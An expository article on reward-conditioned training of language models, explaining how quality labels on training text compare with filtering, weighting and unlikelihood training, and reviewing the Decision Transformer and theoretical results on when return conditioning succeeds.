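# Reward-conditioned training of language models on quality-labelled text

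## Mixed-quality training text and the idea of labelling it

Reward-conditioned training trains a language model on text of uneven quality. A developer scores each piece of training text, writes the score in front of it as a short label, and trains the model on the label and text together in the ordinary way. To get good text from the trained model, a user puts a high label in front of the prompt, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed high labels in training. The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act in ways that earn reward. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a recent large-scale version, Introspective Training, at NVIDIA and describe it in *Introspective X Training*.

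### What next-token training copies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training consists of running through a large collection of text and adjusting the model's parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, the quantity to maximise is

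$$\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_{<i}$ for all the tokens before the $i$-th. To write, the model draws a token from its own probabilities, appends it, and repeats.

That sum does not depend on the quality of $x$. Each token counts equally, whether it comes from a sound proof or a flawed one, and the total over the whole collection is largest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose ten Python files each contain a function meant to return the last item of a list. Three end with `return items[-1]`, which is correct. The other seven end with `return items[len(items)]`, which crashes because the index is one past the end. If the code before that point is the same in all ten files, the model that maximizes the total gives `-1` a probability of 0.3 after the opening bracket and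 `len` a probability of 0.7, so it writes the bug seven times in ten.

Real models show the same tendency. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, tested it on prompts that contained subtle bugs and an instruction to write correct code. Codex produced more bugs after buggy code than after clean code, so it could write better code than it did after the buggy prompts. The gap grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) suggests this may be because buggy code is probably followed by more bugs in the training data, which larger models imitate more closely.

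Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, studied how particular training files affect the code a model generates. They took 16,899 one-line bugs from open-source Java projects, along with programmers' later fixes, and checked which versions appeared in the public code collection used to train several models of 3 to 15 billion parameters. They then gave the models the code leading up to each line and sampled five continuations. The models reproduced the buggy line far more often than the fix, especially when the training data contained only the bug. StarCoder2-7B assigned the fix a higher overall likelihood in 62% of pairs when its training data contained only the fix, compared with 44% when it contained only the bug. He, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Bridging Generation and Training*, reviewed 114 papers on defective generated code and list training data as one cause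 alongside model design, later training, prompting and how tokens are sampled.

### The terms of reinforcement learning, applied to text

Lambert (2025) introduces the basic terms with a thermostat in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The state is the current situation, here the room's temperature, and the action is turning the heater on or off. The reward is a number that measures how good the action was, here 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule or model that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a recorded episode, so a thermostat that keeps the room within that range for 50 of 60 readings earns a return of 50. The return-to-go at any point in the episode is the sum of the rewards still to come.

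For text, the prompt is the situation and the response is the action. The language model is the policy. It gives the probability of each next token, and the product of those probabilities is the probability of the whole response. The reward is the score given to the response by a judge, which is a classifier or a second language model that rates text. Lambert points out that the usual language setting is simpler than the thermostat's, because the response does not bring about the next prompt and a single reward covers the whole response. The episode therefore has one step, and the reward equals the return. The language setting is harder in another respect, because a judge's score is an estimate, whereas the warmth of a room can be measured with a thermometer. A model trained on the scores also learns the judge's mistakes.

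Offline reinforcement learning means learning to act well from a fixed record of past behaviour and its rewards, with no new trials. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a widely used tutorial, describes the task as finding the best policy that a static dataset allows. Behaviour cloning is simpler: it trains a model to imitate the recorded actions without using their rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that cloning assumes an expert produced the record, whereas offline reinforcement learning can also learn from mediocre behaviour.

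Ordinary next-token training is behaviour cloning applied to text, and web text is far from a record of expert behaviour. Once a judge has scored the text, it has the form of an offline reinforcement learning dataset, with situations, actions and rewards all fixed in advance.

### Four uses of a quality score

The judge gives the three correct files a score of 1 and the seven faulty ones a score of 0. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) sets out the training objectives for the main ways a developer can use such scores.

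Filtering drops every text that scores below a threshold and trains on the rest. The model then sees only `items[-1]` and writes it every time, but it has three files to learn from instead of ten. In practice, filtering removes most of the text. For the open model *Olmo 3* (2025), rule-based filters alone cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that DCLM-Baseline, a standard pipeline that adds a quality classifier, kept 2.1% of a web sample.

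The discarded text still has some value. Seven files with a wrong index still contain valid Python, sensible variable names and perhaps a dozen other functions that work. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. Among models with at least 330 million parameters, those trained on the raw sample did best, given enough passes over the data. The study mainly measured how well a model predicts clean text from clean context, which does not show what the same model writes after a buggy prompt.

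**Weighting.** A developer can keep all ten files but give the good ones more weight. Reward-weighted regression, one of the methods Korbak and colleagues tested, multiplies each text's term in the training sum by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the text's score and a smaller $\beta$ makes the weights differ more. With $\beta = 1$, a correct file counts 2.7 times as much as a faulty one, and the probability of the correct index rises from 0.30 to 0.54. With $\beta = 0.25$, it counts about 55 times as much, and the probability is 0.96. The faulty files then have almost no influence, so weighting is nearly the same as filtering.

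**Pushing away.** The seven faulty files can also serve as examples of what to avoid. Unlikelihood training raises the probability of tokens in good text as usual, and for text below the threshold it maximises $\log(1 - p)$ for each token, weighted by a coefficient $\alpha$. At the opening bracket this works as intended, and the probability of `-1` goes to 1. But the penalty applies to every token of the faulty line, including those that also appear in the correct line. All ten files have the word `return` in the same place. Three of them push its probability $p$ up and seven push it down, so training maximises $3\log p + 7\alpha\log(1-p)$, and the best value is $p = 3/(3+7\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1$ that is 0.3, even though the word is correct in all ten files. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces this damage but also weakens the training against the actual error. Preference optimisation, the family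 of methods that includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), also makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, but does so more carefully.

**Labelling.** The last option keeps all ten files at full weight and puts a quality label in front of each: "good" before the three, "bad" before the seven. Training is next-token prediction as before, except that the label $c$ is now part of what the model predicts from:

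$$p_\theta(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c).$$

The index `-1` follows "good" in all three cases, and `len` follows "bad" in all seven. A user who puts "good" in front of the prompt as the requested label gets the correct line, and one who puts "bad" there gets the bug.

The labelled model and the filtered model therefore behave identically on the disputed line. They differ on everything else in the files, because the labelled model was trained on ten copies of it and the filtered model on three. Korbak and colleagues say the purpose of labelling is for the model to learn from undesirable content without imitating it in use. The formula alone does not guarantee that knowledge passes from text labelled bad to text requested as good, so this has to be tested by experiment.

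### Two sources of the idea

Researchers first put labels in front of training text to control a model's topic and style. The best-known early example is CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters that Keskar, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce trained on 140 gigabytes of text (*CTRL*, 2019). Every training sequence began with a control code naming its source, such as Wikipedia, Books or Reviews, and some had further codes. The researchers took these codes from information that came with the text, such as a discussion forum's name, a web address or the stars on an Amazon review, so they did not need anyone to rate the text. Given only the codes "Reviews" and "Rating: 5.0", CTRL wrote about a hair product that was "the best thing on my hair", and with "Rating: 1.0" it wrote about "a complete waste of money".

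That pair of samples was produced by the same mechanism as reward conditioning, but the rating measures how much a customer liked the product. A one-star review can be accurate and well written, so the one-star code did not train CTRL to write worse. For control codes to work as quality labels, someone has to score the text itself.

The idea of using earned reward as the label came from reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed giving the network a command to earn a certain reward within a certain time, whereas most methods predicted rewards from actions. The training examples come from past behaviour. For any stretch of it, the method adds up the reward earned and treats what the agent did as the right answer to the command "earn that amount in that time". Since every pair of start and end points gives an example, a single trial of 1,000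 steps yields about half a million. In use, the operator asks for a high reward, even twice the most ever achieved, and relies on the network to generalise.

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) independently arrived at nearly the same method in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. They observed that actions that led to a mediocre return are perfect examples for a policy meant to achieve a mediocre return. Their agent alternated between acting with a target value as input and training on all its recorded actions, each relabelled with the value it actually achieved. The results were respectable but well short of the best reinforcement learning methods of the time. They also depended on implementation details, such as how the target value was fed into the network. The network did much better when the target multiplied its internal signals, which made the target harder to ignore, than when the target was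 just one more input.

Kumar and colleagues also worked out how labelling relates to weighting. They looked for the policy with the highest expected return among those that stay close to the recorded behaviour. Writing $\tau$ for an episode, $Z$ for its return and $p_\mu$ for the distribution of the record, the solution is

$$p^*(\tau, Z) \propto p_\mu(\tau \mid Z)\; p_\mu(Z)\, e^{Z/\beta}.$$

Reward-weighted regression weights every episode by $e^{Z/\beta}$ in training. Labelling can produce the same distribution by learning $p_\mu(\tau \mid Z)$ without weights and applying the exponential only when choosing which $Z$ to request. In the ten-file example, a labelled model that receives the label "good" 54% of the time and "bad" otherwise writes the correct line as often as the model weighted with $\beta = 1$. With labels, the developer can wait until after training to choose how strongly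 to favour good text, and can change that setting without retraining.

Both 2019 methods let the agent keep gathering experience. Later work, including the Decision Transformer (2021), applied the idea to fixed datasets. By the end of that year, *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) had described a family of methods that turn reinforcement learning into conditional, filtered or weighted imitation. These correspond respectively to labelling, discarding and weighting data.

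Labelling has some clear drawbacks compared with the other three uses of the same scores. The model has to represent bad text as well as good, and Emmons and colleagues found that their conditioned policies generally needed larger networks than is usual for imitation. The model can also still produce bad text on request. Finally, labelling depends on coverage, meaning how often the requested label occurs in the training data. The model may learn enough if three files in ten are good, but may not if only three in ten million are.

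The gains are less predictable, as a robotics study shows. In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained three robot-control models on the same 5,000 human demonstrations, using quality scores to filter, weight or label them. Compared with plain behaviour cloning, the best-performing kind of label raised the success rate from 57.4% to about 58.0% on one model, from 25.8% to 27.8% on a second, and from 5.1% to 8.8% on the weakest. On the second model, filtering beat labelling in every matched comparison.

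## How the Decision Transformer acts on a requested return

The 2019 methods trained a network to output an action given the current situation and a target. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) used a transformer for this, the type of network that language models use. They wrote each recorded episode as a sequence, with the return-to-go before every situation, and trained the network to predict the actions. Later work on return conditioning for text, games and robots usually refers to this algorithm.

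### Training and use, step by step

An episode of $T$ steps becomes a sequence of triples, one for each step in order:

$$(\hat R_t,\; s_t,\; a_t) \quad \text{for } t = 1, \ldots, T, \qquad \text{with } \hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_T,$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $r_t$ the reward and $\hat R_t$ the return-to-go. The single rewards do not appear. They would tell the network what the agent has already earned, whereas the next action should depend on what it still has to earn. Take the thermostat that kept the room in range for 50 of 60 readings. Its sequence starts with a return-to-go of 50. If the room was in range at the first reading, the second step carries a 49, and otherwise it carries a 50 again.

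The network takes the last $K$ steps as input, each with a return, a state and an action, for a total of $3K$ tokens. Chen and colleagues set $K$ to 20 for most of the simulated robots and to 30 or 50 for video games. A learned linear layer turns each return, state and action into a vector of the same size, except that game screens go through an image network instead. The three tokens of a step also share a vector that encodes the step's number. As in a language model, each position can use only what came before it.

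The training loss covers the actions alone. At the position of $s_t$, the network has the return-to-go and the state but not yet the action, and it has to predict $a_t$. When the actions come from a fixed list, such as the buttons of a game, training maximises

$$\sum_t \log p_\theta\left(a_t \mid \hat R_{t-K+1}, s_{t-K+1}, a_{t-K+1}, \ldots, \hat R_t, s_t\right).$$

For continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, the Decision Transformer is trained to minimise the squared error in its predicted actions. Chen and colleagues found no benefit in also predicting the states or the returns. The training objective does not favour high returns, so an episode that earned 5 counts as much as one that earned 50, and the network learns which actions go with which return.

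To use the trained model, an operator picks a target return and supplies the starting state. The model outputs an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state. The program subtracts the reward from the target, appends the action, the new target and the new state to the sequence, and repeats the process until the episode ends.

Subtracting the reward earned so far keeps the request consistent with the training data only as long as the agent roughly keeps up with the request. Suppose an operator asks the thermostat for 55 out of 60, and it misses six of the first ten readings. It has earned 4, so the remaining request is 51. Only 50 readings are left, so no training episode can contain that combination.

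### Short routes from random walks

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a graph of 20 nodes joined by one-way edges. The agent has to reach a goal node and receives a reward of −1 at every step until it gets there, so the return-to-go is minus the number of steps left. The training data are 1,000 random walks of ten steps each, with no demonstrations of good routes.

Two made-up walks show how a model can produce short routes from such data. In the first, the agent goes from S to A, turns off to B, and reaches the goal G six steps after A. In the second, it starts at D and goes through A and C to G, which is two steps after A. The data therefore contain node A with a return-to-go of −6, followed by a move to B, and node A with −2, followed by a move to C. A model that receives −2 at A moves to C. An agent that started at S would then travel S, A, C, G, a three-step route that appears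 in neither walk.

For this to happen, the request at A has to be −2, and the subtraction rule would not produce it. The best return on record from S is −7. After one step with a reward of −1 the request becomes −6, and the model turns off to B. In this experiment, therefore, Chen and colleagues had the model predict returns as well as actions, and drew a new return at every node. They multiplied the model's probability for each return by a factor that favours short routes:

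$$P(\hat R_t) \propto P_{\text{GPT}}(\hat R_t \mid \text{past}) \times (T + 1 - k)^{10},$$

where $k$ is the number of steps that the return stands for and $T$ is 10. The factor is $9^{10}$ for a two-step route and $5^{10}$ for a six-step route, so it favours the shorter one about 357 to 1. The model's own probability still matters, because a return that it considers impossible at that node stays impossible.

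The resulting routes were close to the shortest possible ones, and 15.8% of them were combinations that no training walk contained. The benchmark experiments in the same paper used a fixed target return, from which earned rewards were subtracted, and no such factor, so the model had less scope to join pieces of different episodes.

### The results of 2021

The Decision Transformer became known through its results on two sets of benchmarks, Atari video games and D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour for offline reinforcement learning. For each Atari game, it was trained on 500,000 steps, 1% of those recorded while another agent was learning to play. Chen and colleagues used nine D4RL datasets, which come from three simulated walking or hopping robots and mix mediocre and expert behaviour in different proportions. The main comparison was with conservative Q-learning, which estimates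 the return from each action and keeps its estimates low where there is little supporting data. On the scale below, 0 is random play and 100 is a professional player for Atari or an expert policy for D4RL.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
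| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| D4RL, mean of nine datasets | 74.7 | 63.9 | 47.7 |

(The paper gives 46.4 as the D4RL mean for behaviour cloning, but its individual scores yield that figure only when a fourth robot, Reacher, is included.)

The Atari scores are averages of three training runs that varied widely, with a spread of 97.5 points either way on Breakout. On Qbert the Decision Transformer did no better than plain behaviour cloning, so conditioning on a requested return did not improve the score there.

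The Decision Transformer later lost its lead on D4RL. Chen and colleagues had taken the scores for conservative Q-learning from an earlier publication. When Emmons and colleagues reran that method on a corrected release of the datasets, its scores averaged 80.6 over the same nine. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) report in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that training the Decision Transformer on five times as much data raised its average Atari score 2.5-fold.

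Another result from 2021 matters more for text. Chen and colleagues took the three datasets for the Hopper robot and moved all of each episode's reward to the final step. The Decision Transformer's scores hardly changed on two of the datasets and fell from 67.6 to 60.7 on the third. Conservative Q-learning's scores collapsed, in one case from 111.0 to 9.0. That method has to pass its estimates back from the end of the episode one step at a time, whereas a return-to-go includes the final outcome at every step.

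The same pattern appeared in a small maze where the agent gets a reward for reaching a door only if it picked up a key two rooms earlier. After training on 10,000 episodes of random actions, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, conservative Q-learning 13.3% and behaviour cloning 1.6%. A judge's score for a whole document is also a delayed reward.

### How closely the model follows the request

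The Decision Transformer needs a target return, which Chen and colleagues chose by hand. For most of the robots they requested about an expert's return, but for HalfCheetah they requested half of that because its datasets contained lower returns. On Breakout and Pong they requested roughly the highest return in the data, and on Qbert and Seaquest about five times the highest.

They also varied the target over a wide range and plotted the return that the model achieved. The two were highly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. Newer measurements are much less favourable. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) ran 30 episodes at each of many targets on the nine D4RL datasets. The Decision Transformer's root-mean-square error was 21.4 points on the 100-point scale. On HalfCheetah, one of the near-perfect cases of 2021,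 its behaviour barely changed with the target. The gap between the two sets of results may partly reflect which targets each group tried, since no model can follow a request for returns that the robot never earned in the data. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the error was still 19.8 points on the HalfCheetah dataset that includes expert episodes.

Emmons and colleagues found a similar gap in a dataset for the Walker robot that combines a mediocre policy with an expert one. Their return-conditioned model achieved about 70 when they asked for 100, and about 105 when they asked for 110. The data contained two clusters of episodes, and changing the request only switched the model between them. They ended up tuning the target separately for each group of tasks, which requires trial runs that offline reinforcement learning is supposed to avoid.

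A model can score well without following the requested return. Yang and Zhang added a training penalty for cases where a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated return. The average error fell to 9.0 points and the average score rose to 95. But two rival methods that steer the network towards high-value actions also scored well, at about 90, while missing their targets by more than 30 points, because they produced good behaviour whatever the request. This would be a defect in a robot that has to walk at a chosen speed, but it would matter less to someone who only ever requests the best performance.

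### Requests beyond the data

The model's behaviour is hard to predict when the requested return exceeds every return in the data. On Seaquest, Chen and colleagues obtained higher returns than in any recorded episode by requesting them. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the training objective does not constrain what the model does with such a request. The model has only been trained to fit actions to returns that occurred, so it might continue the trend, repeat its best known behaviour or do something useless. All three fit the training data equally well.

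*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) tested how closely the Decision Transformer matches a requested return when the best episodes are deleted from two D4RL datasets before training. The model often strayed from the requested return where few episodes remained. The paper's method, Doctor, generates several candidate actions and uses a separate value estimate to choose among them. When the requested return is higher than any in the remaining data, Doctor tends to pick the best candidates available.

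Another solution is to have the model predict the target return. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained a single model of 200 million parameters on 41 Atari games. Typical returns differ between games and from one moment to the next, so a fixed target would have been a poor choice. They moved the return in the sequence so that it comes after the screen image and before the action. They also included the return in the loss, so the model learns which returns are likely from the present position.

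In use, it draws a return at every step, with a preference for high ones:

$$\log P(R_t \mid \text{expert}, \ldots) = \log P_\theta(R_t \mid \ldots) + \kappa\,\frac{R_t - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}} + \text{const.}$$

Returns run from −20 to 100 and $\kappa$ is 10, so every 12 points multiply a return's weight by $e$, or about 2.7. Suppose the model gives a return of 20 a probability of 0.8, a return of 44 a probability of 0.2, and a return of 80 a probability of 0.0001. The preference multiplies the weight of 44 by 7.4 relative to 20, and that of 80 by 148. The model then draws 44 about 64% of the time, 20 about 35%, and 80 less than 1%. The requested return is usually higher than the most probable one, but rarely one that the model gives a very low probability. This is the exponential weighting that Kumar and colleagues derived in 2019, with $\beta = 12$, applied again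 at each step. Lee and colleagues found that a simpler version, which draws 128 returns and keeps the highest, worked similarly well.

The training data came from agents at every stage of learning, 4.1 billion steps in all. Averaged over the middle half of scores, the agents reached 101% of human level and the model reached 126%. The model beat a cloning model on 31 of the 41 games. Models trained on a single game did better, and Lee and colleagues trained the large model only once because of the cost. The comparison with cloning is still the clearest evidence from games that the return itself helps, because the two models had the same data, size and architecture.

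### Which parts of the design matter

The Decision Transformer combines a new architecture with the older idea of conditioning on returns. Emmons and colleagues tested that idea without the transformer by giving the state and the desired average reward to a plain network with two hidden layers and no memory of earlier steps. On the nine D4RL datasets from the table, this network averaged 71.7, compared with 74.7 for the Decision Transformer, so most of the benefit for these robots did not depend on the transformer.

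On Atari, by contrast, when Chen and colleagues cut the context to a single step, the score fell from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong and from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout. They suggest that the network uses earlier steps to identify which of the many recorded policies is playing, then continues in the same manner. Lee and colleagues found that a transformer beat a convolutional image network trained on the same returns. The convolutional network still beat conservative Q-learning at every size they tested, which suggests that architecture and conditioning each contribute.

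In Emmons and colleagues' experiments, the choice of what to condition on had the largest effect. In a set of mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross, their network scored 25.6 when given a desired reward and 53.5 when given the location of the goal. On a set of kitchen tasks, it scored 1.0 with a reward and 54.0 with a goal. A reward of 1 indicates that an episode succeeded, while a location also indicates where the robot was going. To provide this extra information, the designer must know what the reward stands for.

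The Decision Transformer was much less successful with data from random actions. It averaged 3.8 on three such datasets, hardly better than the 2.9 for behavior cloning, while conservative Q-learning reached 10.1. Requesting a high return is of little use when almost none of the training data achieved one.

Prediction error on held-out data was also a poor guide to performance. In the kitchen tasks, Emmons and colleagues compared networks of different widths, with and without dropout, a technique that limits overfitting. The networks had nearly identical errors, but the returns they earned differed by a factor of up to 1.4. A model can predict recorded actions well on average and still act poorly when given the return requested at test time.

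### From episodes to labelled documents

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Each state already contains all earlier actions, so the sequence doesn't need to list them separately. If the whole text has a single score, the Decision Transformer's training objective reduces to $\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$, the same objective used to train on text with a quality label $c$.

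The two main examples differ in how many labels they give each text. Cui and colleagues put one label or written critique in front of each document. Korbak and colleagues, who compare their method to the Decision Transformer, put a "good" or "bad" token in front of every sentence or line of code, and found that this worked substantially better than one token per document. Labelling shorter units puts each label closer to the text it describes. Even so, each token describes only the sentence or line that follows, so it is more like a reward than a return-to-go.

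Usually no judge scores the text while the model is writing it, so there is no reward to subtract and the requested label stays the same from the first token to the last. The Hopper experiment with delayed rewards is the closest match, because its requested return also stayed the same until the episode ended.

Labels for text are also usually words. The Decision Transformer passes its return through a linear layer, so an operator can enter any number, including five times the maximum. Cui and colleagues use five labels, from "low" to "high", written with the model's existing vocabulary. A user cannot request more than "high", which rules out one kind of extrapolation. A written critique allows it again, since a user can describe a text that is better than any in the training data. A critique may also give the model more information than a score does, as the goal's location did for the maze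 robot.

Both groups include the labels in the loss, as Lee and colleagues did with returns, so the model also learns how common each label is. The Atari model predicts the return after seeing the screen, so it can choose one that is high but plausible for that screen. Cui and colleagues place the label before the whole document, so their model predicts it without having seen the prompt, and an easy question gets the same "high" label as a nearly impossible one. Korbak and colleagues place a label before every sentence, so their model predicts the later labels after seeing the earlier text, but it still predicts the first label before seeing any.

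Each text has a single score that is never updated, so the label does a simpler job than it did for the robots. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) argue that when the reward comes only at the end, the return-to-go only marks which episodes are good and which are bad. If so, discarding the bad episodes and cloning the rest should produce much the same policy. On D4RL with delayed rewards, cloning the best tenth of the episodes averaged 78.2, compared with 75.4 for the Decision Transformer, and used a network with about half as many parameters. Lee and colleagues found the opposite on Atari, where a smaller version of their model did better with all the data than with the best tenth, and also beat cloning on that tenth. Whether labelled text is more like the robot tasks or the Atari games depends on how much the model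 can learn from the poor examples.

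## What a reward-conditioned model learns, and when it fails

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a reward-conditioned model learns how often each action was taken in a given situation, among recorded episodes that earned the requested return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues used this fact in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) to work out when such a model earns the return an operator requests. They studied simulated robots and small decision problems, but the mathematics also applies to text.

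### The recorded behaviour, reweighted

Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the recorded behaviour takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $g$ be the return-to-go. There are two ways to write the probability of seeing both $a$ and $g$ from state $s$:

$$P(g \mid s)\;\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\;P(g \mid s, a).$$

Dividing by $P(g \mid s)$ gives Bayes' rule for the conditioned policy:

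$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\;\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

The policy multiplies each action's recorded probability by the ratio of how often the action led to the return $g$ to how often $g$ occurred from that state overall. An action that led to $g$ twice as often as average therefore becomes twice as likely. In the ten Python files, the index `-1` has a recorded probability of 0.3. Every file that contains it is good, compared with 0.3 of all files, so the ratio is 1/0.3 and the new probability is 1. An action that never occurs in the record keeps a probability of zero, whatever return the operator requests.

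### When the model earns what the operator requests

The main theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues concerns episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. It has three conditions:

- Coverage: from every starting state, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes earn the requested return.
- Nearly deterministic outcomes: each action in each state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and anything else happens with a probability of at most $\epsilon$.
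- A consistent target: after each step, the request falls by exactly the reward earned, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

If $f(s_1)$ is the return requested at the start and $J(\pi_f)$ is the average return that the policy earns, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

The left side is the average shortfall. For example, if episodes have ten steps and one recorded episode in ten earned the requested return, the shortfall is at most 0.12 out of a possible 10 when unusual outcomes have a probability of 1 in 10,000 per step. When that probability is 1 in 100, the bound is 12, which guarantees nothing. With no randomness, the bound is zero, so an operator who requests the best achievable return gets it, as long as the record contains it.

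The term $1/\alpha$ appears because luck can explain a larger share of successes when successes are rare. If 1% of the recorded episodes earned the requested return and 1% had a freak outcome, the freak outcomes could account for every success, and copying the agent's actions in those episodes might gain nothing.

The theorem assumes unlimited data. For finite data, Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive a bound on the additional loss. This bound also grows with $1/\alpha$, and one part of it shrinks with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving that part takes 16 times as much data. They don't know whether learning has to be that slow.

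In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for continuous rewards, where an outcome only has to be close to the usual one. They also tested a version of the Decision Transformer that is given a target return and a limit on safety cost. It exceeded the limit on some tasks and was far too cautious on others. To fix this, they adjust both the target and the limit through careful trial runs.

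### Requests that select luck

The factor in Bayes' rule measures the chance of getting a return of exactly $g$, which can be high for an action whose average return is low. Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with a single choice between two actions. With their $\epsilon$ set to 0.1, one action always gives a return of 0.9, and the other gives 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Each action is taken in half of the recorded episodes, so out of every 100 episodes, on average 50 have a return of 0.9, five have a return of 1 and 45 have a return of 0.

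An operator who wants the best result requests 1, the highest return in the record. All five episodes with that return took the gamble, so

$$\pi(\text{gamble} \mid g = 1) = 0.5 \times \frac{0.1}{0.05} = 1.$$

The model gambles every time and earns an average reward of 0.1. The safe action would earn 0.9, and even plain behaviour cloning would earn 0.5. More data would not help, because the model has learned the conditional probabilities correctly.

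In this case the operator could fix the problem by requesting 0.9. Another of their examples has no such fix. One action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1; otherwise the return is 0. The recorded behaviour takes the better action only 10% of the time. In 100 episodes, the better action succeeds in nine of its ten attempts and the worse one in nine of its 90. A model asked for 1 therefore takes each action half the time and averages 0.5, compared with 0.18 for the recorded behaviour and 0.9 for always taking the better action. The only other return in the record is 0, so requesting a different return would not help.

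Conservative Q-learning estimates an action's average return, so a rare win doesn't mislead it in the same way. Bhargava and colleagues found that the method did best when outcomes were highly random and the data were poor.

### Good parts of different episodes

The probability $P(g \mid s, a)$ also depends on what the recorded agent did after the action. A good first move gets no credit if the agent always made mistakes later.

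Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a two-step example. In some recorded episodes, the agent begins at a start point and goes to a midpoint half the time and to a dead end otherwise. At the midpoint it always makes the wrong move, so all of these episodes earn 0. Other episodes begin elsewhere, reach the same midpoint, and make the right move, which earns 1. The record therefore contains both halves of a winning route from the start point, but no episode from there earned 1. A request for 1 at the start point has no coverage, so Bayes' rule does not determine the action. With a request for 0, the model reaches the midpoint half the time and then copies the wrong move, because the request is still 0. Q-learning would first learn that the midpoint is worth 1, and then that going there from the start point is also worth 1.

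Memory can make this worse. The Decision Transformer takes the earlier steps as input, so its prediction at the midpoint can depend on where the episode began, and every recorded episode that reached the midpoint from the start point continues with the wrong move. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a similar problem in which a point has to move around a wall. When the usual recorded move from the start led towards useful paths, Emmons and colleagues' network, which has no memory, did almost as well as the Q-learning methods, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. When the researchers added recorded paths leading the other way, the network without memory failed too, so its earlier success probably came from copying the usual move.

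Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, found the same limit on one of the Hopper robot datasets. They retrained each method after removing progressively more of the best episodes. Conservative Q-learning generally scored higher than the best episode left in the data, but the Decision Transformer never did.

Coverage can also become very small even when the data contain every useful action and only the recorded agent's choices are random. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the first move leads to a good branch or a poor one. The agent receives a reward of 1 each time it repeats the right action on the good branch and 0.5 each time on the poor branch, but it receives nothing more after its first mistake. The recorded agent repeats the right action with probability 0.1 on the good branch and 0.5 on the poor one.

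Suppose an operator requests a return of 5. An episode can reach it through five repeats on the good branch, with probability 1 in 100,000, or ten on the poor branch, with probability about 1 in 1,000. Nearly all the recorded episodes with a return of 5 therefore took the poor branch, and so does the model. Only returns above $H/2$ are impossible on the poor branch, and finding one example takes about $10^{H/2}$ episodes, which is ten billion for episodes of 20 steps. Q-learning needs only a few examples of each action, because it can calculate the value of repeating one. A hundred episodes would contain about five rewarded steps on the good branch, enough to learn that each gives a reward of 1.

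A simulation by Brandfonbrener and colleagues matched the prediction. They recorded random walks in an environment where each step at the goal gave a reward of 1 and each step in a ring around it gave a reward of −1. Most walks that reached the goal spent more steps in the ring than at the goal, so positive returns were very rare, and neither of the two return-conditioned methods learned to achieve one. Both methods did well when the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal.

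### The same conditions for text

For a language model that receives a quality label $c$, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the next token:

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c) = p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\;\frac{P(c \mid x_{\le i})}{P(c \mid x_{<i})}.$$

A token becomes more likely if the texts that contain it at that point tend to end up with the label $c$. When these probabilities are multiplied over the whole text, the label terms cancel except for the first and last, which leaves

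$$p(x \mid c) = p(x)\;\frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c)}.$$

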